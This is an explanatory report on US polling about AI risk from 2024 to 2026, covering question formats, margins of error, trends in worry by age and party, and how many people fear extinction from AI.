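# Public Opinion on AI Risk in Polls, 2024 to 2026

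## How polls tell worry from priority

Pollsters studying public opinion on AI risk ask people whether AI worries them, which harms they expect, what the government should do about it, and whether any of this affects their vote. In the United States the evidence comes mainly from national surveys, most with 1,000 to 5,000 respondents, and the results can look contradictory. In Pew Research Center's *Attitudes about AI* (2026), a survey from late June 2026, 52% of adults said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Two weeks later Pew Research Center (2026) asked members of the same panel which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about, and 2% gave an answer about technology or AI. These results are compatible, because a person can be more concerned than excited about AI and still most want candidates to talk about something else.

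People surveyed from 2024 onwards had already had the chance to try a chatbot and to hear the warning that AI could cause human extinction. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought AI to a mass public, in November 2022. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Pew's largest recorded jump in concern also came before 2024.

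### One respondent, four answers

A voter can worry about AI without making it a priority. She may tell a pollster that AI worries her and that it might one day wipe out humanity. When asked to name the country's biggest problem, she may still say inflation, because she has just bought groceries. In November she may vote for the candidate who shares her view on abortion, as she has in every past election.

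A voter might worry about AI, think it could cause human extinction, name inflation as her top issue, and choose a candidate because of abortion. Her worry about AI is *concern*, a stated feeling, whatever its rank among her other worries. Her view on extinction is a belief in a specific danger, which people can hold without much feeling if, for example, they put the odds at one in a thousand. Inflation has the most *salience* for her, meaning that it comes up most readily and ranks highest when she says what matters to her. Choosing a candidate because of abortion is *issue voting*. A survey about AI would count her among the worried and among those who think extinction is possible, but a campaign speech on AI would probably not win her over.

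The gap between her last two answers also appears in real polls. In Gallup's monthly survey for July 2026, *Consumption Habits* (2026), 1% of adults named abortion as the country's most important problem. In September 2025, 50% of the 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Voter priorities before 2026* selected abortion as an issue they consider when voting. The share of adults whose vote is decided by abortion is surely between these two figures. Gallup asked about the country's problems rather than people's votes, while Verasight counted everyone who considers abortion, even if it doesn't decide their vote. About 58% of Verasight's respondents said they usually weigh several issues together.

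### What each type of question measures

An *open question* lets respondents answer in their own words, and the pollster then sorts the answers into categories. The best known is Gallup's *most important problem question*: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup accepts more than one answer, so the shares in July 2026 added up to 133%, though most people gave only one. Sorting takes judgement, and Kathy Frankovic noted when she was director of surveys at CBS News that some answers are so idiosyncratic that they are hard to categorise. For example, "computers taking all the jobs" could go under technology or unemployment.

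On a *closed list*, the pollster supplies the issues and the respondent picks one. Some pollsters let people pick their top two or three, which also counts issues that aren't a respondent's first choice. In *Voters Say*, from the partisan polling project America's New Majority Project, 26% of voters chose the cost of living as their top issue and 57% put it in their top three. Other pollsters don't make respondents choose, and instead ask separately how important each issue is to their vote.

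Two Pew surveys show how much results can differ between these formats. In July 2026, Pew asked a random half of its sample an open question about what candidates should discuss and gave the other half a list of five issues. In the autumn, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported how registered voters rated issues one by one. A chart by Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, shows that these ratings count only voters who answered "very important".

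| Issue | Open question, July | Closed list, July | "Very important" to vote, Sept.–Oct. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% | 84% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% | 59% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% | 68% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% | 57% |
| Education | 1% | 5% | 62% |

The July columns cover all adults, and the last column covers only registered voters. This difference matters little, because *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% of registered voters named the economy in their open answers and 5% named healthcare.

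Going from the open question to the list, respondents still give a single answer, but now they have a reminder in front of them. They also have an easier task. In the open half 27% gave no usable answer, against 2% in the other half, in line with Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, which describes ticking a box as easier and quicker than composing a reply. Those missing answers account for about half of what the five listed issues gained. Going from the list to the ratings, respondents no longer have to choose between issues, and this looks like the larger effect. Education gains four points from the reminder and 57 more once nobody has to prefer it to the economy. (The question's subject and the date changed as well, so the split is rough.)

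An issue can score near zero on an open question and very high on a rating. Suppose every voter in a country worried a good deal about AI and slightly more about prices. AI would get 0% on an open question that allowed one answer, but could get 100% on "very important to your vote". A voter could also truthfully rate AI, inflation, abortion and her children's school as very important, and still choose a candidate based on abortion alone.

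The health-policy organisation KFF made a cleaner comparison in *What Issues Are Most Important To Voters in This Election?* (2012), putting the two formats to separate groups within one poll. Among likely voters, 8% volunteered the federal deficit as the most important issue for their vote, while 38% rated it "extremely important". For Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, the figures were 3% and 36%. The format made little difference for the economy, at 59% and 52%. So the format matters most for issues below the top, and AI has been one of those.

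A closed list can also hide an issue. Pew's July list left out AI, and few people name an issue that is not listed. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll taken after the 2008 presidential election in which some respondents got an open question about their vote and others got a list of five issues. Of those who got the open question, 43% gave an answer that was not among the five, compared with 8% of those who got the list. Even when a list includes AI, few people may choose it. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) offered AI as a possible top priority for Congress to 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts, and 1% chose it.

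The political scientist David Repass argues in *Measuring Issues* that open questions deserve more trust than fixed-choice ones. In his account, answers to fixed-choice items do not correlate with the vote, partly because people guess to avoid looking uninformed, whereas the issues people name unprompted are a major component of how they vote. KFF takes the milder view that there is no right way to ask, because open answers show what is at the front of people's minds, while ratings record opinions on matters that may not be. For a claim that AI moved votes, Repass's argument is stronger, because it is so easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned. But even an open question would have to ask why people chose a candidate, which is not the same as asking what the country's main problem is.

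### Who does the asking

Pew uses a *probability panel*, the American Trends Panel. It mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to join. Most members then answer online and a few by telephone. Pew's *Tips for journalists covering polls during election season and beyond* (2024) defines random sampling as sampling in which every person in the population has a known chance of inclusion. The statistics of sampling error depend on that known chance. People who are selected can still refuse. In July 2026, 85% of the panelists Pew approached took part, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused or dropped out at earlier stages.

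Gallup asks its "most important problem" question by telephone, dialling random landline and mobile numbers until it has reached about 1,200 adults. It also runs a randomly recruited web panel, which it uses for many of its longer surveys on AI. Figures from the two should not be combined in one trend line without checking that they are comparable, since people answer some questions differently on a screen than to an interviewer. Pew encountered this problem when it moved its surveys from telephone to web between about 2014 and 2020.

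YouGov, which polls for *The Economist* among others, uses an *opt-in panel*, meaning that volunteers sign up and YouGov weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. PBS's *Your guide to understanding polls*, citing Pew, warns that volunteers may differ from everyone else. This is a particular concern for polls about AI, because people who enjoy online surveys are plausibly more at ease with technology than people who don't. Some web polls report a margin of error anyway. *Trump and AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels over two days in September, gives ±4 points. With volunteers, that margin is valid only if weighting has made them behave like a random sample.

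Still, YouGov repeats its questions regularly, which most pollsters don't. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that long-run comparable data on AI opinion are rare and that two YouGov series, updated twice a year, are among the few sources. If YouGov's volunteers differ from the public by about the same amount each time, the series can still show the right direction of change even though the levels are off.

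The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, run a joint polling centre, AP-NORC, which usually samples from NORC's own probability panel. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) draws on AP-NORC's survey on AI's environmental effects. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut has long polled by telephone. Its *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reported in September that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. Respondents could state this preference without giving up anything else they wanted from a candidate.

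Groups with a stake in AI policy also commission polls. A prominent example is the AI Policy Institute, which favours tighter rules. Their results can still be accurate, but the sponsor picks the questions and decides which results to publish, so the exact wording of the questions matters even more than in other polls.

### When a change between two polls is real

Every random sample misses the true figure by some amount. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* explains the usual ±3 points this way: if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 3 points of the truth. With two polls, either can miss, and they can miss in opposite directions, so the change between them is less certain than either figure alone. For two independent samples the rule is:

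margin of the change = √(first margin² + second margin²)

In a hypothetical example, 44% of respondents say in spring that AI worries them a lot, with a margin of error of ±3 points, and 48% say so in autumn, with a margin of ±4. The margin for the change is √(9 + 16) = 5 points. The measured rise is 4 points, so the true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 9. A reader who compared the rise only with the spring margin of 3 would wrongly conclude that the data establish a trend. When both polls have the same margin, the margin for the change is about 1.4 times as large. Two Pew surveys at ±1.8 therefore need to differ by more than 2.5 points to establish a change, and two Gallup surveys at ±4 by more than 5.7.

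Those thresholds are for answers that roughly half the sample gives. The margin of error is smaller for small shares. For an issue that 2% of a Gallup sample names, it is only about one point, so a rise from 1% to 3% (before rounding) would be hard to attribute to chance, but a rise from 1% to 2% could easily be chance. Subgroups have larger margins because they contain fewer people. Pew gives the example of a group of 160 people within a national poll, which has a margin of about ±8 points. The rule is somewhat too strict when a panel asks many of the same people the same question twice, because part of the sampling error repeats and cancels out. Several polls that move in the same direction are better evidence of a change than any single pair.

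This arithmetic doesn't cover errors that come from the questionnaire, which can be larger. In December 2008 Pew found 88% of people dissatisfied with the state of the country when the question came straight after one about President George W. Bush, and 78% when it did not. Pew therefore tends to put open questions about national problems near the start, before other questions can suggest an answer. The Economist/YouGov (2026) appears to do the same. In the tables of its early October poll, the open question on the most important issue comes third and the questions on AI begin at number 28. Changes in wording can also affect results. In November 2021 the question in Pew's series on AI opened with a sentence explaining what AI programs do. Later versions dropped that sentence, so comparisons that start from the 2021 reading mix the change in wording with any change in opinion.

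## Whether general worry about AI rose

Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Whether worry has risen since then depends on the poll question. Five pollsters have asked the public a general question about AI at least twice in the same or nearly the same words. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has the longest series, with six readings since 2021. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the latest of four yearly readings that Gallup has taken with Bentley University. YouGov (2025) tracked one question from December 2024, and later YouGov surveys repeated it. Quinnipiac University (2026) compares March 2026 with April 2025. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed mostly the same people twice within 2026.

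| Pollster | Question | Middle answer | Sample | Share giving the negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feeling about increased use of AI in daily life: "more concerned than excited" | Equally concerned and excited | 3,488 in 2026, probability panel | Nov 2021: 37%; Dec 2022: 38%; Jul–Aug 2023: 52%; Aug 2024: 51%; Jun 2025: 50%; Jun 2026: 52% |
| Gallup and Bentley | Whether AI does "more harm than good" | Equal harm and good | 5,458 in 2023, 5,835 in 2024, probability panel | May 2023: 40%; Apr–May 2024: 31%; 2025: 31%; 2026: 39% |
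| YouGov | Whether AI's effects on society will be positive or negative | Neither positive nor negative | About 1,100 each since June 2025, opt-in panel | Dec 2024: 34%; Mar 2025: 40%; Apr 2025: 41%; Jun 2025: 47%; Aug 2025: 45%; Jan 2026: 49%; Mar–Apr 2026: 46% |
| Quinnipiac University | Whether AI will do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life | None | 1,397 in 2026, random-dial telephone | Apr 2025: 44%; Mar 2026: 55% |
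| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Whether AI's impact on the US over the next 10 years will be positive or negative | Equal | 1,330 and 1,320, probability panel | Feb–Mar 2026: 41.9%; Jun–Jul 2026: 39.5% |

### Five series, three shapes

Almost all of the rise in concern among Pew's respondents came between mid-December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and early August 2023. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%, and Pew has found no comparable change since. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both used the shorter wording, so the sentence that Pew dropped after 2021 can't explain the rise. Over the same months, the middle answer fell from 46% to 36% and "more excited than concerned" fell from 15% to 10%.

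The latest change in Pew's series, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, is smaller than the 2.5 points needed to establish a change. The true change could be anywhere from a fall of 0.5 points to a rise of 4.5. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) includes a chart headed "Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time", which is accurate for the period since 2021 but not for the period since 2023.

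Gallup's series fell nine points between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, to 31% (*Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), stayed there in 2025, and rose to 39% in 2026. Bentley-Gallup (2023) had 5,458 respondents and the next survey had more, far too many for a nine-point change to be chance. The 2026 rise is very unlikely to be chance either. The share trusting businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from about 23% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026. Gallup describes that as still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024, so the public didn't simply return to its mood of 2023.

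In YouGov's surveys, negative expectations rose 13 points in six months and then stopped rising. After June 2025, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported 45% in August, *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) reported 49% in January, and *AI* (2026) reported 46% around the end of March. The differences among the readings since June 2025 could be due to chance. Negative feeling may have become slightly stronger, as the share answering "very negative" went from 20% in August to 27% in January and then to 24%.

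Quinnipiac University recorded the biggest recent change, an 11-point rise in the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good, in the 11 months between *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The second poll had a margin of error of ±3.3 points, so the rise is well beyond what chance would explain. But the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points, from 38% to 34%. The other seven points match a drop in people with no opinion, from 18% to 11%. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion, and less from people who changed their minds.

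Annenberg's two waves come closest to a clean test, because 1,241 people answered both. Among all respondents the share expecting a negative impact fell by 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −7.2 to +2.4. Among the people who answered twice the fall was 1.4 points, from −5.1 to +2.3. Neither differs from zero with any confidence. Over the same four months opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose by about 12 points, so the survey was quite able to pick up a change of opinion. (Individuals were less steady than the totals. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else.)

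### Why the shapes differ

The polls disagree less when compared over the same period. From 2025 to 2026, the share of negative answers rose by 2 points in Pew's surveys (June to June), 5 in YouGov's (April to April), 8 in Gallup's and 11 in Quinnipiac's. The changes in Pew's and YouGov's surveys are too small to establish a rise on their own.

The polls' headline results look so different because the polls began in different years. Gallup first asked in May 2023, during the months when concern jumped in Pew's series. YouGov's series starts in December 2024 and Quinnipiac's in April 2025, when Gallup's figure was at its lowest. Gallup's results alone show no change from 2023 to 2026 but a sharp rise from 2024 to 2026.

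That can't be the whole explanation, because concern in Pew's surveys didn't dip in 2024. Pew asks how people feel about more AI in daily life, while Gallup asks whether they think AI does harm. A person might try a chatbot, decide that AI does about as much good as harm, and still feel uneasy about seeing more of it. If many people did this in 2024, Gallup's number would fall while Pew's stayed the same. This is a guess, and testing it would require asking both questions in one survey, repeated over several years.

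Offering a middle option greatly lowers the share of people who say AI does more harm than good. In 2026, 39% told Gallup that it does, while 55% told Quinnipiac that it will do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup let respondents answer "equal amounts", and 52% did, whereas Quinnipiac's respondents had to pick a side or decline to answer. The middle option may also explain why Quinnipiac's results changed more over time. Someone who goes from mildly hopeful to mildly worried can answer "equal amounts" both times in Gallup's poll but has to switch sides in Quinnipiac's.

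Even the exact phrasing of the middle answer matters. In a March 2026 poll for *The Economist* about AI's effects on society, YouGov (2026) offered "equally positive and negative" as the middle answer and used "mostly" instead of "somewhat" in the answers on either side. In that poll, 47% gave a negative answer and 16% a positive one. Three or four weeks later, when YouGov used its usual answers, 46% gave a negative answer and 31% a positive one. The change of wording nearly halved the share of positive answers but barely changed the share of negative ones. Many people who will call AI's effects "somewhat positive" seem to regard them as mixed, while the negative answers look firmer.

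The type of panel probably matters less here. Quinnipiac found a rise by dialling random telephone numbers and Gallup found one on a probability panel, so the evidence doesn't come only from YouGov's volunteers. The pollsters also asked people to judge different things (society, the country or their own day). It's hard to separate the effect of this from that of the middle option, since no two of these pollsters differ in only one respect.

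It is safe to say that far more Americans are worried about AI than in 2021 or 2022, and fairly safe to say that their judgement of AI's harms got worse between 2025 and 2026. Pew's 52% in 2026 only equals its 2023 reading, and Gallup's 39% is a point below its 2023 reading, so these polls don't support the claim that worry reached a record in 2026. The Annenberg and YouGov figures also show no sign that general worry kept rising during 2026.

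### Whether AI is moving too fast

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI is developing too quickly, and a clear majority said yes each time. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the earliest of these polls, taken in January among registered voters. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults. YouGov (2026) asked in early May for *The Economist*, and YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks later. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports AP-NORC's late September survey of 2,140 adults.

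| Survey, 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Labow, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The six-point fall in "too fast" answers between the two Economist/YouGov polls, taken three weeks apart, is weak evidence that the public became less worried. The fall is larger than chance would normally produce, given samples of 1,549 and 1,604 people and a margin of error of ±3.5 points in each poll. But the three substantive answers in the first poll add up to 100%, which suggests that YouGov didn't offer "not sure" or left it out of the percentages. Among people who gave a substantive answer, 71% said "too fast" in the first poll and 74%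 in the second.

The same correction raises Pew's 63% to 75% and AP-NORC's 64% to 65%. So these figures don't support the idea that more people came to think AI was moving too fast during 2026. This is a little surprising, because Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even the leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown by the time of the AP-NORC poll. But a different pollster ran each poll, which could easily hide a modest rise. These questions offer no comparison for the years before 2026.

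In a March Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and 38% said about as fast. The question is a poor substitute for one about worry, because a person who expected rapid progress and dreaded it would be in the 38%.

### Younger adults

The flat line in Pew's series since 2023 conceals two changes that nearly cancelled out. Pew's article on young adults breaks concern down by age for every year:

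| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Both changes are well beyond the margin of error for a change in groups of this size, which is roughly 5 points. Worry about AI no longer rises with age, as it once did. Pew emphasizes the young and correctly says that the rise among people over 30 came mainly in the first two years, but it omits the steady fall among those aged 50 to 64.

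Gallup also found that adults under 30 became more negative about AI. The share who said it does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. They went from being less negative than the public as a whole in 2023 to more negative in 2026. Between 2024 and 2025 their figure rose nine points while the national figure didn't change, so some older people must have become less negative. The share of adults under 30 who said they didn't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

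YouGov's polls show the same trend in much smaller samples. Among adults under 30, 44% expected AI to have negative effects on society in August 2025, and 56% did in January 2026. Fewer than 300 people of that age took part in each survey, so the margin of error for the change is about 11 points, and this would be weak evidence on its own. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of people aged 30 to 49 and 37% of those 50 and over.

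The rise from 31% to 55% reflects both people who changed their minds and people who were already worried when they reached adulthood. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026, who make up about two fifths of the age range, were still children at the time of Pew's first survey in 2021. The eight-point rise from 2025 to 2026 is harder to attribute to new adults, since only about a twelfth of the group is new each year.

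Young people were not the most worried group on every question. When Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI, 35% of Generation Z (born from 1997) said "very", compared with 39% of both Millennials and Baby Boomers. YouGov found in early May that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30, and Fox News found a gap in the same direction. Ortutay and Sanders report that by late September, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people over 60. The age gap may have reversed, or the change may come from a difference between the samples, since YouGov's respondents are volunteers and AP-NORC's are not.

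### Democrats and Republicans

Worry about AI is common in both parties, and on some questions they barely differ. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 43% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected AI to have negative effects on society. In January 2026, the figures were 48% and 45%. In Annenberg's summer wave, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected a negative impact on the country.

Democrats and Republicans differ more in how strongly they worry about AI than in whether they worry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned, but 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were *very* concerned. More Democrats than Republicans were concerned about the pace of AI, by nine points and then five in YouGov's May polls and by 22 points (76% to 54%) in AP-NORC's September polling.

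It's not clear that the gap between the parties is narrowing, because trust in companies has moved in different directions in different surveys. Gottfried and colleagues report that in Pew's 2024 survey, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%, widening the gap from one point to 12. In Gallup's survey, Republicans were the most trusting group in 2025 but lost the most trust over the following year, falling from 41% to 35%. The two results are compatible if Republicans came to trust AI companies more after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and then slightly less, since only Pew's comparison spans the change of president. It is much safer to say that both parties lean toward worry about AI than that they are equally worried.

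### More use, no less worry

Chatbot use grew quickly over the same period. Pew's share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, but the question changed. In 2024, Pew asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and asked whether they had *ever used* one. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) used constant wording and also found that AI use rose. The share who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November. Oddly, the share of Annenberg's panel who hadn't used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between the two waves of 2026.

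People who use AI a lot are much less negative about it. In Annenberg's summer wave, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly thought its effects on society would be positive, about twice the share among all adults. Yet worry has not fallen as more people have tried the technology.

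One reason is that most users use AI only occasionally. In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 22% of adults used AI regularly, and only 26% of them expected it to have negative effects on society. Another 43% had used it but not regularly, and 51% of them expected negative effects, not far below the roughly 60% among people who had never used it. If every remaining non-user tried AI and came to think like the occasional users, the national share expecting negative effects would fall by only about three points, too small a change for most polls to detect.

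Regular use is associated with a much bigger difference, but it's unclear how much of that is the effect of using AI. People who like AI are more likely to start using it and to continue, so much of the difference probably existed beforehand. Gottfried and colleagues found that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults, yet concern has grown most among the youngest adults, which is also evidence against the idea that familiarity brings comfort. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's polling, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, at 44% to 12%, so knowing more about AI seems to go with stronger feelings of both kinds.

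## How many people fear that AI could end humanity

In early April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 45% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could wipe out humanity. YouGov has asked this *extinction question* repeatedly since April 2023, so the answers show how the fear has changed. But they are a poor guide to how many people expect extinction. When pollsters asked how likely extinction is, set a time limit, or made people choose between possible causes, they got shares from 4% to 53%.

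### Down ten points and back

| | Apr 2023 | Nov 2023 | Dec 2024 | Mar 2025 | Jun 2025 | Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned | 46% | 43% | 36% | 37% | 43% | 45% |

The first poll, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), had by far the largest sample, at 20,810 adults. YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question in November 2023. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports the December 2024 figure, from 1,110 adults. YouGov surveyed 1,112 adult citizens in June 2025 and 1,099 in the spring of 2026.

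The fall from 46% to 36% is much larger than the margin of error for that change, about 4 points. The rise from 36% to 45% is also too large to be explained by chance. The rise from 37% to 43% in the spring of 2025 is less certain because, assuming a margin of error of 4 points in each survey, it barely exceeds the 5.7 points needed for statistical significance.

Concern was about the same in 2026 as in 2023. The share of people who were unsure rose from 13% to 18%, but concern also changed little among those who gave an opinion, from about 53% in April 2023 to about 54% in April 2026.

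The share of people telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good also dipped after 2023 and returned to its earlier level by 2026, while the concern about AI in daily life that Pew measures did not dip. Fear of extinction may follow people's views of how harmful AI is more closely than their unease about its growing use. But both series have few readings, and the match could be a coincidence.

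In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens a similar question, how concerned they were that "a technology" will end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. That figure doesn't belong in this series, because placing it between 43% and 45% would suggest a dip that may not have happened.

The result is odd because AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so anyone who fears either should also fear "a technology". Yet in April 2023, 66% of Americans were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Even allowing for the three years between the polls, it looks as if many people don't think of nuclear weapons when they hear the word "technology". Naming a danger seems to produce more concern than describing it in general terms.

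### Dreading it and expecting it

Respondents can take "How concerned are you about the possibility" to mean how likely they think extinction is or how much the prospect troubles them. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might answer "very concerned" because the outcome would be terrible. Someone else might think extinction quite likely in a few centuries but answer "not very concerned" because she won't be alive then. Respondents also guess at what a pollster wants to know, and some may feel it sounds callous to say they are "not at all concerned" about the end of humanity.

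In a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens, taken days after the first in April 2023, YouGov asked about likelihood and concern separately. It first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, and 10% said this was impossible. It then asked only the others how concerned they were. 44% of Americans thought this outcome at least somewhat likely, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about it.

For some dangers, the share of people who were concerned differed from the share who thought the danger likely. For "an act of God", 62% thought it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity but only 42% were concerned, perhaps because some believers expect such an end without dreading it. So people can distinguish between fearing a danger and thinking it likely. For AI, similar numbers of people fear extinction and think it at least somewhat likely, though they aren't necessarily the same people.

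YouGov ran this second poll partly because readers had criticised the first, in which the extinction question followed a mention of "profound risks to society and humanity". The new version dropped that lead-in and asked about eight other causes of extinction alongside AI. Concern was again 46%. This is good evidence that the lead-in hadn't inflated the figure much, but not proof, because YouGov changed several things at once. The list of catastrophes could have raised concern while the option to answer "impossible" lowered it.

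It is cleaner to have people rate likelihood and severity separately. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did this with ten-point scales in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their participants thought catastrophic outcomes were less likely within ten years than present-day harms such as bias and misinformation, but rated the impact of both, if they occurred, about equally. Someone who had really pictured the end of humanity would surely rate it as far worse than misinformation. Some participants may have been marking everything near the top of the scale, but the result also suggests that many don't take the scenario literally. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) describes a survey in which 400 registered voters and 120 AI experts also rated likelihood and impact separately, for 18 scenarios.

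The highest figure comes from Yahoo/YouGov (2025), which asked 1,770 adults in October 2025 whether various predictions about AI would come true "at some point in the future". In that poll, 53% thought it very or somewhat likely that "AI will destroy humanity". The whole difference from the 43% who were concerned in June could be because the published October results include no "not sure" answers. When people without an opinion are excluded from the April 2026 results, about 54% were concerned. The shares giving the strongest answer were also close, with 20% calling the destruction of humanity "very likely" in October and 18% "very concerned" in April.

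Fewer people think extinction from AI is likely when asked about a shorter period. In a 2023 survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 22% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years.

| What people said about AI ending humanity | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat likely, October 2025 | "At some point in the future" | 53% |
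| Very or somewhat concerned, April 2026 | None | 45% |
| At least somewhat likely, April 2023 | None | 44% |
| At least moderately likely, 2023 | 50 years | 22% |
| At least moderately likely, 2023 | 10 years | 9% |

These rows differ in wording as well as time limit, and "moderately likely" is a stronger answer than "somewhat likely". But the drop from 22% to 9% comes from one survey that used the same words for both periods, so the time limit must explain it. The same pattern appears when people are asked about extinction from any cause. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 51% thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within a thousand years, and 18% thought this was at least somewhat likely within ten years.

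A question's wording affects the results even when it sets no time limit. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, well below the other figures from questions without a deadline.

Results differ again when surveys ask for a probability. Rethink Priorities (2024) summarises earlier US work in which people estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. For comparison, Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate for outcomes such as extinction was 5%.

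A 15% chance doesn't translate easily into the wording of the other polls. Someone could reasonably call it "not very likely" and still be very concerned about it. People also tend to be bad at estimating small probabilities, and some who answer 50% probably mean that they have no idea. The median is therefore better evidence that many people don't dismiss the danger than that they believe its probability is about 15%.

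### Nuclear war comes first

AI falls well behind the older threats when people have to choose. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three causes of human extinction they thought most likely from a list, and AI came fifth. The table compares these choices with the concern people expressed about each cause in April 2023, when they didn't have to choose.

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 | Picked as one of the most likely, August 2025 |
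|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons or nuclear war | 66% | 55% |
| Pandemic | 53% | 26% |
| Climate change | 52% | 34% |
| AI | 46% | 16% |
| Act of God or religious apocalypse | 42% | 12% |
| Asteroid | 37% | 22% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 2% |

AI also ranked fifth in 2023 (the table omits world war, at 66%, because it wasn't on the later list), but its share was only about a third as large when people had to choose. Nuclear war kept most of its share. Shares fell partly because people could pick only three threats even if they worried about seven, and the two lists differ in other ways. Still, most people who are concerned about AI ending humanity evidently think something else is more likely to do it.

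The result is starker when people can name only one cause. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, an estimated 4% of US adults thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. AI ranked last among the five specific threats listed.

A cap on the number of picks can also distort comparisons between groups. In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. That gap could be due to chance, but even if it's real, Republicans may not fear AI more. Only 12% of Republicans picked climate change, compared with 56% of Democrats, so Republicans had more picks left for other things.

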